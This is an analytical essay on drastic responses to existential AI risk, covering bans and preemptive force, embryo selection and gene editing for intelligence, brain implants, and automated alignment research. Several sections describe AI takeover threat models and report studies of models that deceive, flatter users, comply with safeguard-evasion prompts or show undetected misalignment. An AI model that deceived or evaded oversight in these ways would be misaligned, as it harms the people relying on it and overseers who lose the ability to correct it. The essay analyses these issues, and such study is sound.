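# Self-modification and bold intervention as responses to existential AI risk: when extreme measures are justified

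## The argument from extreme stakes and the measures it is used to defend

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone alive, or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. A number of people who share that fear go on to defend steps they would otherwise refuse. They would engineer more intelligent people, join brains to computers, stop AI projects by force, or quickly build a machine far cleverer than any human and accept a serious chance of disaster. As pieces of policy these have almost nothing in common. What unites them is an argument from the size of the stakes. With M standing for whichever measure its defender has in mind, it goes:

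1. Advanced AI may destroy humanity.
2. Ordinary measures will probably not prevent this.
3. M would lower the risk.
4. The loss that M averts is greater than the harm that M does.
5. So M is justified.

"Ordinary measures" means measures such as safety research inside AI companies, national regulation, and treaties negotiated at the usual pace. Once someone accepts the first three steps, the fourth can seem easy to accept. Even if we count only the eight billion people now living, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation (the probability multiplied by the number of lives). Few measures threaten harm on that scale. Still, a person can reject any one of the steps and accept the others.

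The futurist Jamais Cascio rejected step 1. In a 2009 article in *The Atlantic*, quoted by the Foresight Institute, he expected a stand-alone artificial mind to be "more a tool of narrow utility than something especially apocalyptic". Someone who fears AI more than Cascio did might still question step 2. According to a 2018 essay in Slate, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that broad, indirect improvements to society may shape the far future as much as work aimed at particular dangers. For instance, lifting people out of poverty might produce the scientists who later find solutions.

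Whether step 3 holds depends on what M is, so different people reject it for different measures. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge rejected it for bans, because he thought the military and economic advantages of automation were so large that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reject it for drugs or genetic changes that make people cleverer. In a passage quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, they argue that the growth of scientific knowledge already raises the chance that we will all die soon, and that cleverer people would speed up that growth. If they are right, M makes things worse, and the high stakes are a reason not to adopt it.

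Step 4 can fail even where M works. A measure might reduce the risk only slightly while doing damage that is large and certain, or permanent. One of Vinge's reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and an elite that nobody could ever remove would be a loss on the same scale as those M is supposed to avert.

The move to step 5 needs a further premise, that we may do whatever averts the greater loss. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent person even to save many others can accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5. Even writers who take the stakes very seriously tend not to rely on this premise alone. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defended preemptive force against a country that insists on developing a world-destroying technology (his example was self-replicating nanotechnology, not AI), but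 only if persuasion has failed and the force is no greater than needed. Both conditions apply the necessity test, a centuries-old requirement in the ethics of war and self-defence that no less harmful means would work. The five steps don't require M to pass this test.

### Existential risk, superintelligence and alignment

Bostrom's paper also supplied the field's central term, *existential risk*. He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A car crash can kill one person, and a genocide destroys a people. A worldwide recession affects everyone, but humanity recovers. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

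The second half of that definition covers a world in which humans survive but never again shape their own future. It also covers what Bostrom called technological arrest, so on his definition a permanent halt to technological progress would itself be an existential disaster. (The limits he proposed on dangerous technology were temporary.) A later version of the definition, in his paper *Existential Risk*, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", which makes it clear that the term includes a value judgement. *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the threshold needlessly high and demotes events that cause suffering across the planet to a lesser class. The objection has some force, since Bostrom called the world wars and the Black Death "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. It bears directly on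 step 4, because anyone who regards past catastrophes as ripples will find it easier to accept a catastrophe as a consequence of M.

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Bostrom illustrates how alignment could fail with a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

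In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, the philosophers Karina Vold and Daniel R. Harris (2021) note that people rarely write out the argument that AI poses an existential risk, and they set it out as follows. It may be possible to build an AI with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence. If so, humans may be unable to control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals (the *orthogonality thesis*), so an uncontrollable system might have goals that conflict with ours. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to pursue certain subgoals (the *instrumental convergence thesis*), including improving its own intelligence, which would help it achieve the original goal. Some of these subgoals would be bad for humans. Therefore it is possible to build an AI that threatens humanity's existence.

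That conclusion is only about what is possible. For step 1 to support drastic action, a defender has to add that people are likely to build such a system and unlikely to align it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, make both claims in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies are racing to build it and that researchers are nowhere near knowing how to align it. They add that a researcher who believes he has a solution is not much more likely to have one, and they compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners regularly thought they were about to make gold. Alchemists could be wrong and try again, but on this view no one could recover from the first serious mistake with superintelligence.

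Doubters dispute an earlier step in the argument. Much of the argument has traditionally relied on an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Vold and Harris collect reasons why this might not happen. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns, that designers might leave out the motive for self-improvement, or that resources might run short. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has since become a prominent voice warning of AI's dangers, speculated in 2015 about a "wall of complexity" that limits any mind. Vold and Harris themselves think that AI is less likely to cause extinction directly, which would require something that reaches everyone, than indirectly, such as by disrupting relations between armed states.

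Neither side can offer a probability based on past cases, as an insurer would. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the leading AI companies "will just kill us", but give no percentage. Vold and Harris decline to give one, arguing that nobody can check a subjective estimate of an event without precedent. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes, including AI, below 25 per cent. He called this his subjective opinion and added that a 1 per cent chance would still deserve very serious attention.

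He was surely right about attention, but the number still matters. Any figure between 1 and 90 per cent is enough to justify paying for more research. Whether a war or a gamble with everyone's life is justified may depend on where in that range the figure falls, and that is where the estimates are least reliable.

### What makes a measure extreme

An extreme measure here is one that people defend by citing the size of the danger and that is irreversible, very risky, coercive, or normally forbidden. A measure can have some of these features without the others. A volunteer who has electrodes surgically implanted in her brain, for example, takes a real risk without coercing anyone. An enforced ban on building certain AI systems coerces many people, although a later government can lift it.

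Persson and Savulescu argue that human cleverness endangers us, and they propose biological treatments to make people morally better. The Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* quotes their view that any safe treatment of this kind should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. A measure that alters people's minds can therefore be as coercive as any ban. The table gives a rough assessment of six measures.

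| Measure | Irreversible | Very risky | Coercive | Normally forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implant in a volunteer | Partly: a surgeon can remove the device but not always undo an injury | Yes, for the volunteer | No | No, within a medical trial |
| Choosing an embryo for predicted intelligence | Yes, for the child | Probably not | No, though the child has no say | In some countries |
| Compulsory moral enhancement | Perhaps | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
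| Enforced ban on building superintelligence | No | Only if enforcement leads to conflict | Yes | No: states ban dangerous things routinely |
| Military strike on a state that defies a ban | Yes, for the dead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building superintelligence soon | Yes | Yes, for everyone | Disputed: nobody receives an order, but nobody can opt out | No |

Building superintelligence soon, the last row, is among the least forbidden measures on the list, but if the pessimists are even partly right, it is also the most dangerous. Whether a measure shocks people is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it might do. It is also debatable whether the milder measures are extreme. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that drastic times can call for drastic measures, but they deny that modest enhancement of human intelligence is "particularly drastic" and think it worth having for its own sake.

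The proposals fall into three groups, according to what they act on. Some would change people, through genes, drugs, implants or copying brains into computers. Others would stop AI developers, through law, sabotage or war. The rest would hasten superintelligence, in the belief that it will come anyway or that the world needs its help. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes all three. It accepted force as a last resort and recommended pursuing intelligence augmentation "as vigorously as possible". It also called early superintelligence desirable, because we would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with others, such as nanotechnology.

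Bostrom could recommend all this without contradiction because he was weighing many dangers at once. When the danger is AI itself, stopping and hastening conflict, and steps 1 and 2 do not determine which to choose. Two people can agree entirely about how frightening the situation is and still want opposite things done about it, because they disagree about step 3.

### How the idea developed

Vold and Harris trace the fear that machines will take control to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines gaining supremacy over the world. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control at some stage, as Luke Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. The first of the three responses to be stated clearly was haste. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the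 claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He argued that such a machine would design still better ones and would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Modifying humans entered the discussion as a possibly safer alternative to building AI. In 1993 Vinge discussed "intelligence amplification", which ranged from better networks to direct links with the brain, alongside AI as a way to reach superhuman intelligence. He had hoped to find that it was clearly safer, but by the end of the paper he no longer thought so, partly because humans evolved through deadly competition and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one based on ours.

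A version of the idea reached the newspapers in September 2001, when several reported that the physicist Stephen Hawking wanted humans to alter their DNA to keep ahead of computers. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published his original wording, in which he called for urgent development of a direct connection between brains and computers. He said genetic engineering would be slow because one must wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed about the timing and described the genetic route as "absurdly slow". Anyone who now proposes to respond to AI by raising more intelligent children faces the same objection, and the answer depends on how long AI development can be delayed.

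For most of the following decade, people discussed enhancement as protection against catastrophe in general. Cascio's article, for example, started from the premise, quoted in io9's *Google Is Making Us Smarter*, that humans could survive a bad few decades as they had before, "by getting smarter", and could now do so deliberately, without waiting for evolution. AI was barely among the threats he had in mind.

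On LessWrong, a forum whose members worried about AI more than Cascio did, a user called Roko started a thread in June 2009 on enhancing intelligence to reduce existential risk. It drew 244 comments. A follow-up post, *Cascio in The Atlantic, more on cognitive enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, responded to the main objection, that intelligence merely makes people better at defending their cherished false beliefs. It cited a correlation between average intelligence and atheism across 137 countries, and research in which more intelligent people avoided some cognitive biases, though far from all. Commenters answered, more convincingly, that rich countries have both better schools and better governments, so correlations between nations are weak evidence of causation. None of the evidence was about whether more intelligent societies avoid disasters. The most awkward comment for the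 proposal came from a participant who thought that the gravest risks, including accidents with AI, come from the work of fairly intelligent, well-meaning people, in which case having more such people would increase the risk.

When the idea of human enhancement returned in the 2020s, its aim had narrowed from making the species generally wiser to producing people who could solve AI alignment. *We have to Upgrade* is one of a run of forum posts from 2023 and 2024 about neurotechnology, uploading and human augmentation, many of them written with alignment in mind. The old worry remained that people clever enough to solve alignment might be clever enough to build dangerous AI first. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, blogging as tsvibt (2025), gives several reasons why smarter people would lower the risk on balance. One is that they would produce abundance. People want human-level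 AI for cures, cheap energy and longer lives, so a society that already had those things would have less motive to build it.

That reply depends on changes that take time, as does every plan that begins with people not yet born. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this delay and say that the AI companies therefore have to be shut down first. They argue that enhancement cannot run alongside the race to superintelligence, because even researchers much smarter than Einstein would need years or decades for the work.

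## Raising human intelligence so that people can solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop, but stopping it would leave alignment unsolved. They would most like people smarter than anyone now alive to work on alignment during the halt. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they say that alignment does not look impossible in principle, but looks too hard for humans as they are. Some problems are too hard for the best scientists of their day, or too hard to solve in the time available.

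Proponents hope mostly that extra intelligence would give researchers better judgement about their own ideas. Einstein worked out general relativity from thin evidence, long before clocks on satellites could have shown its effect on time. Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might do this routinely. They might notice when they were rationalising, and might reach the point where the ideas they expected to work did work. They would still make mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident, which matters a great deal if there is no chance to recover from the first serious mistake.

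Yudkowsky and Soares would rather give the job of solving alignment to people than to an equally able AI because people start out "pre-aligned". The smartest humans have much the same brains, emotions and social motives as everyone else, whereas an AI that sounds friendly may have none of these. Enhanced researchers also wouldn't need to become superintelligent, only able enough to design a stable superintelligence that shared human aims.

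The two writers have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, but they call it very uncertain that the plan would work, and they want humanity to pursue several routes that don't rely on AI. Their claim that modest enhancement is not particularly drastic seems right for a gain of a few IQ points. It seems less right for a researcher a step or two beyond von Neumann, and on the same page they write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". Enhancement on that scale is modest only by comparison with superintelligence. This is a problem for their claim, because any enhancement large enough to help may be drastic, and what is available soon may be too small to help.

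### Would a cleverer humanity be safer?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defended enhancement on broader grounds in a November 2025 blog post. He begins with what he calls a "three-line proof", though he admits it isn't really one. He doesn't think a less intelligent humanity would face a lower existential risk, and he finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best one. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

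This applies the *reversal test*, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to expose bias in favour of the status quo. Anyone who opposes moving some quantity in one direction has to say whether moving it the other way would be an improvement. If not, they have to explain why the present value is best.

Critics can answer the test by saying that a less intelligent humanity would be safer, at least from AI. A species not intelligent enough to build AI would face no danger from it, and one slightly less intelligent than ours would presumably face it later. Persson and Savulescu's worry about the growth of science supports this answer. Alternatively, critics can explain what is special about the present level of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen himself gives such an explanation in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists every reason he could find for thinking that human intelligence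 amplification (HIA) would make things worse. The institutions that restrain dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are, and might not keep up if people changed suddenly. But this is a better reason to enhance people slowly than not to enhance them at all.

A more substantial argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, building an AI that causes havoc is easier than building one that helps. People who don't care about safety can also learn from any failure short of catastrophe, while anyone trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt. Benson-Tilsen concludes that more intelligence would contribute more to good outcomes than to bad ones.

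The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Even if alignment needs more ideas than dangerous AI does, each additional thinker may still advance AI more than alignment. Suppose alignment needs a thousand insights and dangerous AI needs ten. Ten new insights in each field would be enough to build the AI but would be only 1% of what alignment needs.

Benson-Tilsen argues that abundance would weaken the motive to build AI and that a richer society could spare more effort for monitoring research and negotiating treaties. In a later forum *FAQ* (2026), he concedes that the effect on motives is presumably not very large, because many people who build AI want money, power or status and would find another justification. The abundance would also come only after the enhanced children had grown up.

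### Embryo selection, germline editing and adult gene editing

Benson-Tilsen uses "strong amplification" to mean a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into one of the best in the world. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares ways of achieving this in a table, though he says several times that he made up the figures. Apart from brain implants and uploading, the main methods are genetic.

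*Embryo selection* is the only one of these methods that parents can already buy. A clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. After about five days an embryologist takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads the DNA. Software then adds up the small effects of very many genetic variants to give each embryo a *polygenic score*. Researchers have estimated these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of many adults. The parents can then ask the clinic to transfer the embryo with the highest score. Live Science (2026) lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that offer polygenic selection, which covers traits from heart disease and depression to intelligence. The practice is so new that nobody has measured the adult intelligence of anyone chosen this way.

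Selection can only pick from the embryos a couple produces. *Germline editing* would change the embryo's DNA instead. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen sequence, which the enzyme cuts or rewrites. In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His data suggested that he had not reproduced the natural protective variant, and that not every cell in an embryo carried the same change.

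He was trying to alter one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most of which shift it by a fraction of an IQ point. A large gain would therefore need many edits, and each would add a risk that the enzyme cuts a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome (an *off-target edit*). Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence and which only sit near the ones that do.

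Some variants affect several traits at once, so selecting or editing for intelligence could change something else. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay by a writer on statistical genetics, gives an example of how poorly these genetic effects are understood. In one British dataset, the effects of children's own genes on their cognitive ability had a correlation of about −0.59 with the effects associated with their parents' genes. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a child's ability when the child carries them tend to be associated with lower ability in the child when only the parents carry them. The essay treats this mainly as a sign of hidden confounding, which may also distort the scores that companies calculate for embryos.

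*Adult gene editing* would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Doctors can already edit some adult cells. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease in which doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back. Doctors would have to edit brain cells in place, so the editing enzyme would have to get past the skull, the membranes around the brain, the barrier between blood and brain tissue, and the immune system, and then reach huge numbers of cells.

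Even perfect delivery might not help much. As the *FAQ* explains, an adult brain has already pruned many of its connections and lost much of its flexibility, and the developmental processes that compensate for a small genetic change in an embryo have stopped. Researchers would also have much less data on adult treatments, because a trial on one volunteer yields a single data point after a year or so, whereas billions of living people provide natural experiments on genes and intelligence. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably drop his own work to join a Manhattan Project-scale effort on adult enhancement. Without one, he expects the adult route to take decades too.

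Weaker treatments for adults may be no easier to find. Another *FAQ*, on why researchers should not start with small gains, says the main obstacle is finding any good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence. Once researchers have one, they can probably develop the method into a strong one. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of projects for people seeking funding, accordingly favours reproductive methods as the most likely to work, though it acknowledges that they can benefit only future children and are harder to refine by trial and error.

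### How many IQ points selection can add

A short formula gives the expected gain from embryo selection:

gain ≈ k × r × 15/√2 IQ points

Here r is the correlation between the polygenic score and measured intelligence, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of its spread. Embryos with the same two parents have about half the genetic variance of the general population, so we divide the standard deviation by √2, which leaves about 10.6 points. k is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average draw. For the best of ten embryos, it is about 1.54. With r = 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 points.

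Each additional embryo helps less. Doubling the number from ten to twenty raises k only to about 1.87. *Science fictions* estimates that going from one embryo to ten gains about ten months of education, and that gaining another ten months would take a thousand embryos. Even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for most couples.

The figure of 5 points assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, which is often false. A child with a high score tends to have parents with high scores, who are likely to be richer and better educated, so part of what the score predicts is the effect of the home. That part doesn't help predict differences between siblings, who share a home, as embryos from the same couple would. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* notes that the value of the companies' product depends entirely on comparing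 genomes from one family, so the relevant test is one on siblings.

Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, ran this test on British twins. They compared nearly 7,000 unrelated people with 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings but the same age, though fewer took the tests at any one age. The score's correlation with general cognitive ability in early adulthood was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 between twins. For adult height the drop was much smaller, from 0.61 to 0.53, so comparing twins doesn't in itself eliminate a score's predictive power. With a correlation of 0.15, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains about 2.5 IQ points.

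A newer score, built for a commercial product, seems to do much better. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, it achieved about 0.36, or about 0.46 after a correction for the unreliability of the 13-question test that the volunteers took. The correction is reasonable because parents care about ability, not noise in the test. But the makers have kept the formula secret, and the editor who published the work acknowledged that outsiders therefore can't verify how accurately the score predicts. Until someone does, the plausible range for the best of ten embryos is about 2.5 to 7 points.

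In 2014, when polygenic scores were less accurate than they are now, Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* predicted that selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. The pseudonymous writer Gwern extended their analysis in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Assuming that common variants explain about a third of the variation in intelligence, Gwern calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 9 IQ points. *Science fictions* uses studies of siblings to arrive at a lower maximum of 6 points.

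| Basis of the estimate | r | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, twins | 0.15 | 2.5 points |
| Lin and colleagues, unrelated people | 0.30 | 5 points |
| Commercial score, siblings | 0.36 | 6 points |
| Ceiling in *Science fictions* | 0.37 | 6 points |
| Commercial score, siblings, corrected for test error | 0.46 | 7 points |
| Gwern's upper bound | 0.57 | 9 points |

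None of these gains would turn a clever child into a researcher more capable than von Neumann, but they could matter if many parents used the technology. If every child in a country gained 5 IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share above 145 would nearly triple, from about 1.4 in a thousand to 3.8. Most parents don't conceive in clinics, though, so any such change would come slowly.

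A large gain for one person would take repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make "very large changes" possible. Researchers would take cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine them with others to make new embryos, and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Six rounds at 5 points each would give 30, before allowing for diminishing returns. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown this way, but doing this in humans still requires advances in stem cell biology. Errors in the score would also accumulate along with the gains.

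### Would they grow up in time?

An embryo chosen today would not be a working researcher until the second half of the 2040s. Yudkowsky and Soares think the next breakthrough in AI could kill everyone "in 2028 or 2032 or whenever". Benson-Tilsen thinks that AI capable of taking over the world could arrive within ten years or take many decades. He accepts that reproductive methods would be "almost totally useless" if it arrives within fifteen years.

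Others doubt that enhancement would arrive before human-level AI, even if AI takes longer than some expect. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, which he thought was later than Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, predicted. His "wild guess" was that strong enhancement was about 50 years away, because he expected doctors to wait for one lightly modified generation to grow up healthy before attempting more. Another commenter replied that with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion, researchers could have the technology within 5 or 10 years, though the children would still have to grow up.

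Benson-Tilsen replies to the time objection partly by arguing that people are too sure about short timelines. In his view, current systems owe most of their ability to the enormous quantity of human work they were trained on, and they remain well behind people at learning from few examples and producing good new concepts. If so, their rapid progress is weaker evidence than it seems about how soon they will overtake us. This argument became harder to sustain in 2026, when Anthropic reported that its autonomous agents had outperformed human researchers on an open problem in machine learning, proposing their own ideas and running their own experiments. The problem had a clear measure of success, so the result doesn't refute him, but it is some evidence against a sharp division between copying human work and adding to it.

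He also has a reply that doesn't depend on long timelines. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives between year 40 and year 50 is then 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 per cent. So work that brought humanity's rescue forward from year 50 to year 40 would cut the total risk by about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year, which makes arrival within seven years more likely than not, the same work would still cut it by about 1 point.

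One percentage point of extinction risk is a great deal, but the calculation assumes that enhanced researchers would solve alignment. If they had only a one-in-five chance, the benefit would fall to a fifth. The plan also relies heavily on a halt to AI development. Suppose the first enhanced researchers start work in 25 years. If dangerous AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that they start before it arrives is about 7 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it is 28 per cent. An enforced halt that cut the annual chance to 1 per cent would raise their chance of starting in time to 78 per cent.

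Benson-Tilsen fairly argues that a pause without progress on a lasting solution is like bailing out a boat without patching the hull. His argument supports starting enhancement research early, but not treating enhancement as a defence against AI that may arrive in the next fifteen years.

### Would they speed up AI instead?

Gifted people are already paid well to build AI, and if there were more of them, many would presumably do the same. Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that the effect may be even worse, because alignment may benefit less from extra talent than ordinary AI research does. An AI researcher can run an experiment, see whether it works, and combine the result with other people's. In alignment, the most important problems may not appear until the dangerous system exists, and progress often means learning that a whole class of solutions fails. Hundreds of fairly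 clever people can therefore advance AI in parallel, while alignment may benefit only from a few extraordinary ones.

That distinction is a problem for current embryo selection. A gain of a few IQ points across many families mostly produces people who are somewhat cleverer than they would otherwise have been. If Benson-Tilsen's suspicion is right, those are the people who help AI research most and alignment least. Only stronger methods, which don't yet exist, would favor alignment over AI research.

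A halt would reduce this danger but not remove it. Governments can find large data centres, which use a lot of power and many specialised chips. They would struggle to find a small group developing new algorithms on ordinary computers, the kind of research that brilliant people would speed up most. So a halt lasting decades might get harder to enforce just as the first enhanced generation came of age.

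Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter researchers would also see the danger more easily. Someone who understands exponential growth well becomes alarmed by an epidemic at the first thousand cases, and someone who really understood superintelligence might be just as quick to stop building it. AI developers can currently dismiss critics as less expert than themselves. This would be harder if most of the smartest people in the world, including people who plainly knew more about AI than the developers did, told them to stop.

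A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Perhaps the ability to see what matters most, and to act on it, has little to do with IQ. For the participant, this was probably the "most salient crux" in judging enhancement. Benson-Tilsen called it a good question and said he was still thinking it through, but he guessed he would still place a high value on enhancement, and also on finding ways to influence other traits. The observation counts against expecting people to take up the problem, or refuse to build AI, merely because they are clever, though greater intelligence could still help those who are already trying to solve alignment.

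### Would they share everyone else's aims?

The case for enhancing people instead of machines depends on people being "pre-aligned", but many brilliant people have had terrible aims. An enhanced group might also develop its own aims. Benson-Tilsen imagines a first cohort who mostly know one another and therefore make the same mistakes. Both they and everybody else might trust the cohort's judgement too much. If the public persecuted them, they might stop caring about the public. Parents who choose a controversial technology may also be unusually willing to break rules, and might raise their children to do the same.

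He also considers a more basic worry, that we would raise IQ because that is what we can measure. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength without an adult's self-control would be a menace. People who became more intelligent but no wiser might be dangerous in the same way. Nobody has a test of wisdom comparable to an IQ test, so nobody knows how to select for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that fear of a power grab is reasonable. They think the problem is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic at the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. These conditions are sensible for enhancing adults but fit embryos much less well, because an embryo has no record of altruism to inspect. Someone could instead select trustworthy researchers from among the enhanced after they had grown up, but those not selected would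 still have the same abilities.

Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be open to everyone. He thinks that limiting it to morally good people is mostly infeasible and ethically fraught, and that wide access would strengthen the majority who want to restrain reckless developers. This is a good answer to the fear of a ruling elite, but only if access is wide in practice. It may not be, because fertility treatment is expensive and the first users of a new technology tend to be rich. Wide access also means giving up most of the control that Yudkowsky and Soares want over who becomes enhanced. It would concentrate power less than a small, carefully supervised team would, but more people could then misuse their abilities, including by building dangerous AI.

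The risk that some enhanced people will have bad aims should be weighed against the risk from AI. An enhanced human with bad aims is one mortal person whom other enhanced people can oppose, while a superintelligence with bad aims might copy itself and face no equal. So the risk from enhanced people doesn't defeat the case for enhancement, provided that the increases in intelligence are gradual enough for others to notice and respond.

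### Could AI do the research instead?

Using AI systems to solve alignment could avoid the wait for a new generation of people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it can't be done safely. They think an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be clever enough to be dangerous. People also don't know what a correct solution looks like, so they couldn't train an AI specifically to find one or check the one it offered.

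In August 2026 Anthropic reported a direct attempt to automate part of the work. It asked its model Claude to find training methods that would correct ten known kinds of misbehaviour in other models without making them less capable. The ten included deception, sycophancy (flattering the user) and compliance with prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Claude could propose a method, test it, and try again. To check whether improvements extended beyond a particular test, the researchers also used safety tests withheld from Claude and a tool called Petri, which puts a model through long, deliberately difficult conversations.

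Claude found methods that improved the results for all ten. On deception, its methods closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers' methods closed 20 per cent. According to Anthropic's full write-up, the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger (the company's summary gives 4.7).

These impressive results are evidence against any blanket claim that AI can't contribute to alignment research. They are less relevant to the problem Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Each kind of misbehaviour was already known and came with a test that gave Claude a score to improve. A superintelligence might fail in ways that nobody has thought to test for, and a model 4.5 times larger than another may be nowhere near superintelligent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that its products can make AI safe.

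Anthropic's later work shows how hard it is to rely on tests. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find before release. It is also unclear whether using more AI agents as researchers would make the work more trustworthy. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

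Automated research still has a large advantage over enhancement because it already exists. A government that halted the development of more powerful AI could let researchers keep using today's models for work on alignment and biology. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that AI designed narrowly for biotechnology might speed up the development of human enhancement. The case for raising a generation of supergeniuses would weaken if existing models made real progress on alignment during a halt, and strengthen if they got stuck on the parts that nobody can test. If they did get stuck, researchers who had started work on enhancement early would have lost less time.

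## Joining human minds to machines

A brain implant would work in an adult, whereas researchers raised from selected embryos would need decades to grow up. Engineers could also improve implants without waiting for a new generation. Elon Musk, the best-known defender of the idea, founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He expects AI to leave unaided humans far behind, and in 2020 he gave the company's mission as "If you can't beat em, join em". Sam Altman reasoned similarly in a 2017 blog post, which the philosopher Émile Torres quotes (Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). He wrote that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could work out "what a successful merge looks like". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.

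"Merging" can mean several things. An implant might let people exchange information with AI faster, or it might add to their cognitive ability, for instance by letting them hold more in mind at once. A computer might also replace the brain by running a detailed copy of it. Success at one of these is weak evidence that the others will work. For example, an implant that lets someone move a cursor by thinking does not make her better at mathematics.

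In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls for "the accelerated fusion of man and machine" because he finds it hard to imagine how people could otherwise keep a collective grasp on the world. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who want to go beyond human limits tend to describe doing so as both a test of survival and fate. But even if merging were inevitable, it might not make anyone safer.

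### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a person tries to move her hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, fire in a pattern that depends on the direction of the movement. A spinal injury can stop these signals from reaching the muscles but leave the pattern largely intact.

To install Neuralink's device, a surgeon removes a disc of skull and a robot sews very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex. The electrodes sit close enough to neurons to pick up their spikes, and the implant sends the data to a computer wirelessly. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first such operation on a person, in January 2024.

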